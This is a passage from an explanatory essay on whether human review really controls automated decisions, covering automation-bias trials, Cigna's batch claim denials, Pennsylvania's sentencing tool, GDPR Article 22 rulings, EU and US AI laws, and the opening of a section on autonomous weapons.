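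Redden and colleagues propose that anyone who wants to introduce a system should first have to explain publicly how it will avoid the failures of earlier ones. This would let a cancellation in one place influence decisions elsewhere. Amsterdam's officials had studied the earlier scandals and still built another fraud model. But because of what they had learned, they tested it on a small scale and published enough for outsiders to check it, and they stopped within months of seeing the results.

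## Does keeping a human in charge avoid the problem?

Amsterdam meant Smart Check only to flag welfare applications, leaving the decisions to city employees. This is the most common compromise between automating a decision and refusing to automate it. The agency gets the speed and consistency of software, and a person can catch its mistakes and consider the individual case. If the compromise works, institutions could use software in every consequential domain while people still made the decisions.

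Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, a term whose legal meaning is disputed. Fourteen require officials to keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none of the seven defines that word precisely. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can provide effective oversight. Green argues that most of the evidence suggests they can't, and that the policies make flawed software look safe enough to use.

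He adds that oversight can shift blame onto the wrong people. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers deserved some blame, but they had not chosen the system.

### What a reviewer needs

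A caseworker who reviews a flagged welfare application needs time to read the file, so this kind of oversight doesn't help when a machine has to act faster than anyone can read. She also needs information that the program lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. If she sees only the score and the figures behind it, she can do little more than redo the program's calculation.

A caseworker who reviews the program's decisions must be able to recognise a mistake, and she may lose that ability if she no longer judges applications from scratch. She also needs the authority to overrule the program. Finally, disagreeing must not be riskier for her than agreeing. If she clears an application that the program flagged and it turns out to be fraudulent, her manager will ask why she ignored the warning. If she accepts a mistaken flag, the applicant suffers and the manager may never hear of it. A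 caseworker in that position has good reason to agree with the program even if she has no automation bias.

Several of the policies Green studied rely on explanations to give reviewers the information they need. But he cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from Jabbour and colleagues, who gave clinicians systematically biased advice. The clinicians became less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

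Competence is also an awkward requirement, since organisations usually buy a program because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. Green thinks that judging a program's prediction is harder than making one's own. That seems too pessimistic where the reviewer has information the program lacks. Green mentions a study in which staff overrode many of the errors made by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child neglect in a Pennsylvania county.

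### What people do with bad advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six patients. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

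The doctors given unaltered suggestions scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given some suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the gap in correct leading diagnoses on the altered cases was about 29 points.

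The trial had no group without ChatGPT, though, so some of the gap between the groups given good and bad advice may reflect help from the good advice rather than harm from the errors.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 doctors with similar training. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose suggestions again contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the program's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each suggestion, a traffic light based on ratings from three AI models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Better information evidently helps, but here it came from more AI models, and a doctor who relies on the traffic light has no protection when the models share a mistake.

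Experience helps too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the product. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

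In these experiments the researchers made the machine err far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and the number of patients harmed in practice also depends on its error rate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a trial of the developers' own program, in which pathologists became less accurate after seeing its answer in only 0.6 per cent of observations and improved more often than that. *AI Consilium* cites reviews published in 2026 which find that, for several kinds of diagnosis, doctors assisted by language models do better on average than doctors alone, though the results vary and publication bias is a substantial risk. Doctors can therefore benefit from a program overall and still be bad at catching its mistakes.

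*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a less favourable balance. Medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 per cent, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as about 7 per cent, which is 38 out of 560. But in many of the 560 assessments the AI's advice wasn't wrong, so the experts must have yielded to wrong advice at a higher rate than this. Time pressure didn't make them yield more often, though it seemed to make their errors larger.

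#### Recruiters

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview in 1,526 hiring scenarios. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people. Names and memberships indicated each candidate's race, and the researchers used work histories that other people had rated as similar in quality. In some scenarios, participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI.

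Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favored one group, they favored it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Their hiring experience made no measurable difference. Some followed the bias even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

Because the candidates were similar, anyone who followed the AI could defend each choice. The discrimination appeared only in the pattern across many choices. A recruiter who reviews one shortlist at a time never sees that pattern, so checking each recommendation more carefully would not reveal the discrimination.

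The experiment may overstate the problem in real recruitment, where candidates differ more and recruiters have more at stake. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) analysed a working recruitment platform and found that human recruiters' lists were fairer to both sexes than the AI's. Outcomes were fairer when recruiters deliberated more. This supports human oversight, provided that employers give recruiters time to deliberate.

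### A hundred hours for 300,000 claims

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, found a way to avoid the expense of that review. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated its PXDX system, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for it. When they don't match, the system marks the claim for refusal, and a company doctor signs the refusals in batches. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors never opened the patients' files. One of the doctors said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

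According to company documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact average, because even if she had done nothing else for eight 40-hour weeks, she could have given each claim only nine and a half seconds.

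If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or eight weeks' work for about 78 full-time doctors.

Cigna's plans for one nerve test show why it did not hire more reviewers. The company had been paying every claim for the test. In 2014 it estimated that adding the test to the list would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, which involves a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, the reviews would have cost $3.56 million, so Cigna could save money by refusing these claims only if it did not review them properly.

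The doctors were short of time, and a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared gave them an incentive to work quickly, even though their job was to catch errors. Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5 per cent of them to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

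Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that patients had already received the care, so a refusal left them with a bill but did not deprive them of treatment.

If the former employees are right, these decisions were automated, because the list determined each outcome and nobody considered the claim itself, even though a doctor officially made every decision. A company with such a system could tell a regulator that a human makes all its denials, as several insurers told the American commissioners in the survey. PXDX also needed only a table of diagnoses and treatments, not artificial intelligence in the modern sense.

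### Judges who ignored the machine

Pennsylvania's courts had the opposite problem. In 2020 the state introduced the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which adds up points for factors such as age, sex and previous convictions to estimate the risk that someone will be convicted again. If the risk is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on a form sent to the judge, as a suggestion to order a report on the defendant before sentencing. The aim is to help judges find more candidates for alternatives to prison.

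For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two judges regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a report. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in such tools than most, so the others are unlikely to have used it much more. The commission's own analysis found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

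Some judges objected on principle. About half worried that the tool ignored the defendant's humanity, much as Susienka does, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But the most common reason was that they found the tool useless. They already had habits for when to order reports, and many found the reports unhelpful. Others didn't know where the recommendation appeared. One judge phoned a supervisor during the interview because they didn't believe their county had such a tool.

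A judge who has never heard of the tool can't be resisting it, but campaigners, lawyers and probation officers had deliberately resisted it earlier. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 statements about the tool, nearly all hostile, and removed the most controversial parts one by one. Earlier versions would have shown judges a detailed risk score. The campaigners did not get the tool cancelled, but they helped make it too weak to matter, and a Philadelphia organiser welcomed the result as considerably less damaging.

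It is less clear whether defendants gained. The tool was supposed to reduce differences between counties in who gets a report, and those differences remained. But a report can take 60 days or longer, so a judge who followed the tool might have kept a low-risk defendant in jail that much longer while waiting to learn whether he needed to be detained.

Research from other states shows that judges can make justice less equal when they depart from a tool's recommendations. Pruss summarises a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool was meant to get more people released before trial, but it did not increase releases overall, and it widened the racial gap. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score.

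But the Virginia tool would also have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, and they prevented some of that harm by departing from it. Allegheny County's child welfare staff likewise reduced the racial disparity that their tool's recommendations would have produced. We can therefore conclude little from a judge's freedom to disagree until we know whom the disagreements help and hurt. Where courts do not record this, no one can claim the departures as a success.

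### How a regulator could check

To check whether people really make an organisation's decisions, a regulator might start by counting how often they overrule the machine. According to Green, guidance from European and British data protection authorities warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An invented example shows how far this count could mislead. A program judges 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, and four reviewers each check all 1,000.

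| Reviewer | Overrides | Correct overrides | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 10 | 180 |
| Overrides only glaring errors | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| Reads each file carefully | 100 | 80 | 40 |

The careful reviewer removes more than half of the errors and the random one nearly doubles them, although both have the same override rate. An employer could also meet an override target by telling staff to reverse one decision in ten. If the program made only one error in 1,000 claims, a careful reviewer would hardly ever overrule it. Green objects to the idea that frequent overrides are a good sign. He argues that if a program needs so many, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

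Review time is easier to measure, and it can expose the worst cases, since nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. But a longer review is weak evidence of thought, because staff can leave a file open while they do something else, and Wilson's participants followed biased advice even though they had four minutes for each scenario.

The accuracy of overrides is a better measure. In a yes-or-no decision, overrides reduce the total number of errors only if more than half of them are correct. But the reviewer who catches only glaring errors makes only correct overrides and still misses 95 of the 100 errors, so a regulator also needs to know what share of the errors reviewers catch. Sometimes nobody can find out whether an override was correct. If a judge jails a man whom the tool would have released, we never learn whether he would have offended.

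Successful appeals are a poor substitute. PBS cites federal data showing that American insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of them. Even if 80 per cent of those appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only 16 denials in every 10,000. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the regulator couldn't assume that 80 per cent of the other denials were wrong too.

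A better test would copy the medical trials. The regulator could add cases with known errors to the reviewers' ordinary work, count how many they catch, and withdraw the cases before anyone acts on them. With 100 planted cases, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points at most. The errors would have to be realistic and rare, since reviewers who expect frequent errors will read more carefully than usual. For bias of the kind Wilson and colleagues studied, the regulator would also have to compare decisions across groups, because no single file would look wrong.

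Reviewers could also record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Green cites evidence that this improves decisions, and it would let a regulator see how often the machine changes people's minds. But the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still gave up 38 right answers. Having reviewers judge each case first also costs nearly as much as having no machine, which will tempt employers to let staff enter a hasty guess.

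Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to obtain public approval based on that evidence. An agency whose reviewers missed most of the planted errors would then have to justify its program as if it had no reviewers.

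## Can the law keep decisions in human hands?

Most rules about automated decisions require only that a person take part, or that one be available afterwards. Few legislatures require an organisation to prove that its reviewers catch errors. The best known of these rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them.

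### Article 22 step by step

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), had its first chance to interpret the article in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Its judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), lists three conditions that must all be met for the article to apply.

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies only if a decision has been made. The GDPR does not define "decision", and judges have interpreted it broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.

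The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains this as processing without human intervention. The article does not specify how much a person must do to count as intervening, so an employer may argue that a signature is enough.

Finally, the decision must have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit has legal effects, because it changes what the state owes a person. Refusing a loan does not change the applicant's legal rights, but it may matter to her just as much. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples. The fuel pump's rejection of Colin Allen's card would meet the first two conditions, but a court might well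 decide that it was not significant enough.

An organisation may still automate a decision that meets all three conditions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Stricter rules apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about someone's health, religion or ethnic origin.

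Each exception requires safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide the same minimum and also require sound statistical methods and measures against error and discrimination.

Unless an exception applies, the article requires a person to take part before the organisation decides. Under an exception, the organisation can let the machine decide and wait for complaints. There may be very few, just as few Americans appeal when a health insurer refuses to pay.

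The judges held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, although it describes a "right". An organisation can therefore break it even if nobody has invoked that right.

### When a score is already a decision

A woman whom the judgment calls OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused her after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the details it used and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

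Under this defence, she could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to explain an automated decision, because it had not made one. The lender might have made one, but it could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges called this a gap in legal protection and closed it by treating the score as the decision. They relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, whoever calculates the score has made an automated decision, even if an employee of the lender signs the letter.

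The ruling therefore covers some of the nominal human review that a narrower reading of "solely" would have allowed. But the judges did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another refuses 60 after its staff have looked at their circumstances. The first bank's practice looks like the one in the case, but the second's might fall outside the ruling. SCHUFA could calculate the same score in the same way for both banks, yet be making a decision about the first bank's applicant and only providing information about the second's. To be sure it was obeying the law, it would need to know how lenders use its scores.

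The case also involved three parties, and the judges stressed that two companies could both escape the rules by dividing the work between them. A company that calculates a score and has its own staff approve it cannot create quite the same gap, since it holds all the information. A court could extend the reasoning to such a company, but this judgment does not settle whether it applies.

The judges did not forbid credit scoring either. They sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed it, as the law firm Michalsons notes. The Wiesbaden judges already had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

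### What an explanation must contain

People can contest a decision only if they know something about how the organisation reached it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her credit as insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing this ruling didn't know what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over, so it asked the CJEU.

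According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. The judges suggested telling the customer how much the result would have changed with different data.

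An invented scoring rule shows what this could involve. A lender starts everyone at 300 points, adds a tenth of a point for each euro of monthly income and two points for each month at the current address, and subtracts 80 for each missed payment. It accepts anyone with at least 450. An applicant who earns €1,500, has lived at her address for 20 months and has one missed payment on record gets

300 + 150 + 40 − 80 = 410

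A loan applicant scores 40 points below the lender's cutoff. She would have passed with €400 more in monthly income, with another 20 months at her address, or without the missed payment on her record. All three explanations are true, but if she never missed a payment, only the last would let her discover the mistake. A lender that told her only about her income would conceal the error without lying. The CJEU requires more than a true explanation, because she must be able to understand which data the lender used.

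Even a full explanation doesn't oblige the lender to change its rule. An applicant who lost points for moving house could point out that she moved for a better job, which makes her a safer borrower, and the lender could still subtract the points.

Companies can still claim trade secrecy, but they no longer decide whether the claim succeeds. They have to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A country may not impose a blanket rule denying access to trade secrets.

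### The court that stopped SyRI

Automated systems can also be challenged under human rights law, not just Article 22. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI, the Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, citing the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

SyRI allowed government bodies to combine records on matters such as work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing. A risk model then picked out people officials might want to investigate. Civil liberties groups and a trade union federation sued the state. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour to avoid detection.

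The judges accepted that the state has a legitimate interest in preventing fraud and may use new technology for it. But they found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that interest and the intrusion into people's lives. Because the model was secret, nobody outside the government could check whether it was sound or whether it discriminated, and people could do little to defend themselves. The authorities had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, which made the risk of discrimination more serious. The judges therefore held that the legislation was not binding, and the government did not appeal.

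The judges in SyRI did not need to decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22, which is the main advantage of a human rights claim. In SyRI, as in Smart Check, officials were supposed to investigate before anyone lost a benefit, so the state could have argued that people made the decisions. Under Article 8, the judges could consider what the system did to people's private lives before any official decided anything.

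But the ruling was limited, because much of the judges' objection was to secrecy, which a government can fix without giving up risk scores. Amsterdam tested Smart Check three years later, having published far more about it than the state ever published about SyRI. A court applying the same reasoning to Smart Check would have had much less to object to, although the Participation Council's complaint that scoring everyone was disproportionate would have remained.

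### Four legal tools

Legislators who want to limit automated decisions can ban particular uses, require a human to decide, let people opt out, or impose duties on whoever automates the decisions.

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest prohibitions. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned several uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring (rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment) and systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime based on profiling or personality alone. In July 2026 the EU added a ban, effective in December, on tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) described a draft that also covered tools whose makers should have foreseen this misuse.

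A prohibition does not depend on tired or hurried reviewers, but legislators have to define what they are forbidding. The word "alone" leaves a large gap in the rule on crime prediction. The rule does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A formula like Burgess's, which considered the prisoner's offence, might therefore remain legal. The act also treats some tools for predicting reoffending as high-risk instead of banning them.

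From July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed this rule into law on 30 September 2026 as part of the No Robo Bosses Act, and GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the act's text. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must drop the output. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and, if she asks, describe the data about her that the system used.

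The second rule matters more than the first, because few employers will admit that nobody was involved. But the act doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over it. A more serious weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data the system used. If the software marks a warehouse worker as slow because a scanner failed to record half her parcels, a manager who checks the scanner's records will also conclude that she was slow. The manager might discover the fault by talking to the worker's supervisor, which the act allows but doesn't require.

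Several states have similar rules for health insurers. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified professional to make any refusal based on medical necessity. Later that year, Texas went further and barred the companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make such refusals, even in part. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment.

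California's privacy agency also completed rules in 2025 for businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. These businesses must tell people beforehand and generally let them opt out. A business usually need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 2027 to comply. The No Robo Bosses Act leaves these rules in place for the employers they cover.

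The rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To show that a person is really involved, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, considers it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This definition is much better than the one in Article 22, but it doesn't require that the reviewer have enough time or be able to disagree without risking her job.

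An opt-out lets the people affected choose, which accommodates defendants who, as Susienka observes, might prefer a machine. But people have to notice the option and understand what they would gain by using it. Even then, an applicant who needs a flat by Friday may not want to wait for a person to read her file.

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems put the burden on those who build and use the software instead. They cover many systems used in hiring, credit, welfare, policing and the courts. A developer must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The act mentions automation bias by name. An employer or agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties could in principle prevent harm that no individual would notice, such as a hiring program's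 preference for one group, but most of them do not apply yet.

### Delays and retreats

These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but on 29 June the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a law that postponed them (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). The duties for systems used in fields such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

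Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the official reason for the delay: the technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late. That is a fair reason for some delay, because a company cannot easily follow unwritten standards. The European Commission had proposed making the start date depend on conditions, but the member states and Parliament insisted on fixed dates. An open-ended condition would have been worse for people subject to these systems, because it would have given those who wanted more delay a reason to keep the standards unfinished.

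In November 2025, the Commission also proposed amending Article 22. At present, a company that relies on the contract exception has to show that the automated decision is necessary. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, argues that the proposal would let companies justify automation by how they had designed their own service. Almost any organisation could then call automation necessary because it had advertised fast decisions. A lender, for example, could promise an answer within ten seconds, and no loan officer can read an application that quickly.

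She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a group that campaigns against the change, but member states seem to have had doubts too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the governments' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. Four more drafts had followed by June, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The governments agreed their position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' summary of it, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, mentions no change to Article 22, but it is short and could have omitted one. Parliament had not adopted a position when The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* appeared later that month. For now, Article 22 still applies in the form the CJEU interpreted.

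Britain has already relaxed the GDPR's prohibition on making significant decisions by machine. After leaving the EU it kept its own version of the GDPR, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. An organisation may now make most significant decisions by machine if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old prohibition still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

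The British safeguards closely resemble those that already accompanied the EU's exceptions, but a British lender no longer has to find an exception before it automates a decision. However, the new law defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which should make it harder for lenders to avoid the safeguards by having someone simply sign off on automated decisions.

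In the United States, the pressure comes from both state and federal politicians. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in consequential decisions. In August 2025, the state legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

California's act on dismissals is also narrower than its sponsors first wanted, because Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, protected independent contractors, and required employers to give notice before they used most systems. Contractors include many of the drivers and couriers whom software manages most closely. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports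 that Newsom's veto objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to limit state AI laws. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and it threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and earlier that year the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on such laws. California still passed its act nine months after the order, but a small state that relies on federal money might hesitate to do the same.

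| Rule | Main effect | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Forbids solely automated significant decisions, with three exceptions | In force, with changes to the GDPR under negotiation |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Forbids listed uses of AI | In force since February 2025, with an addition due in December 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Impose duties on developers and users | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
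| UK Articles 22A–22D | Allow most automated decisions, with safeguards | In force |
| California's insurance law | Reserves medical refusals for qualified professionals | In force since January 2025 |
| California's privacy rules | Give people an opt-out or an appeal | Existing users must comply by January 2027 |
| California's No Robo Bosses Act | Requires a person to corroborate dismissals and discipline | Starts in July 2027 |

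### What the rules have changed

The SyRI judgment changed the most, because it stopped a national system. The judges did not have to assess how carefully officials had studied each case, and the government could not comply by hiring someone to sign forms.

Article 22 has produced results more slowly. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and it rejected her complaint in June 2020. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, more than five years after her complaint, but the case then went back to Germany. By that time, SCHUFA said it had already erased the disputed score. The Austrian customer had a final judgment in her favour but needed a second set of proceedings to establish what it entitled her to. Later applicants should benefit from being able to cite these rulings, but few people would spend years in court over a €10 phone contract.

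People have also used Article 22 to expose human oversight that was only nominal. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but it failed to show what the reviewers had done. The court therefore found that their part in most of the cases had been little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had made the decisions.

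Laws that simply require a human decision have a worse record, if Cigna's former employees are right that its doctors signed refusals without opening the files. California's insurance law could fail in the same way unless regulators check how long the professionals spend on each decision and how many errors they catch. The wording of Texas's ban on partial automation avoids this problem, but to enforce it an inspector would still have to find out what was on the doctor's screen.

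The effect of the AI Act's prohibitions is harder to see, because nobody knows what companies would have done without them, such as how many would have sold software to read workers' emotions. No court can have tested the high-risk duties before they apply, though some companies may have begun preparing for the original start date.

The No Robo Bosses Act is also untested, but unlike Article 22, it shifts the burden of proof to the employer once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to discipline an employee. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employee rarely knows what her manager read before dismissing her, but the manager can keep a record. Employers therefore have a reason to document real reviews, and those that cannot produce evidence should lose the case.

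Whether employers conduct a proper review depends partly on the penalty for skipping it. The act sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper review takes $150 of a manager's time, an employer that cares only about money will skip it unless the chance of a penalty exceeds 30 per cent. The state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek court orders, punitive damages and legal fees, which could make violations far more expensive for a large employer. But these officials have to bring the cases, and an employee who never receives the required notice may not know there is anything to report.

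## Can machines be prevented from deciding whom to kill?

An employer in California that breaks the rules on automated dismissals may have to answer to the state's labor commissioner. Armies have no comparable supervisor, and a government that insists on human decisions may lose a battle to one that does not. If automated decisions can be resisted in war, they can probably be resisted anywhere. But more than 160 governments have called for international rules on autonomous weapons, so people who think automation is inevitable also have to explain why that opposition would fail.

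### From suggesting a target to attacking it

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The definition covers some simple devices that use no AI and excludes a drone whose remote pilot chooses every target. The roboticist Ronald Arkin uses a similar definition in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* and adds that autonomy in this sense does not require free will. Officials and experts still argue about the details, and Tan complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) that no one can agree on what the term means.

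Four systems show the steps towards full autonomy.

| System | What the machine does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated drone | Carries the weapon | Finds the target and orders each attack |
| Targeting software | Suggests targets | Chooses among them and orders each attack |
| Phalanx, a gun that defends warships | Finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles | Switches it on, watches and can stop it |
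| Harpy, an Israeli flying bomb | Searches for enemy radars and dives into them | Launches it |

Armed forces have used autonomous weapons such as Phalanx and Harpy for decades. Ships need automatic guns because missiles arrive too fast for a crew to deliberate. For the same reason, a person who can stop a machine may not have time to judge what it is doing. If 60 drones reach a ship within two minutes and an officer needs ten seconds to consider each one, she can consider only 12, and the machine decides about the other 48.

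Shooting down a missile seldom endangers a civilian, but attacking a radar might. Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, notes that Harpy can look up whether a radar is friendly but cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school. Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, wanted a ban on robots that roam freely and choose targets to kill. Arkin thought such robots might one day protect civilians better than soldiers do.

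### Arkin's governor

Arkin's argument starts from how badly people behave in war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he cites a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Seventeen per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

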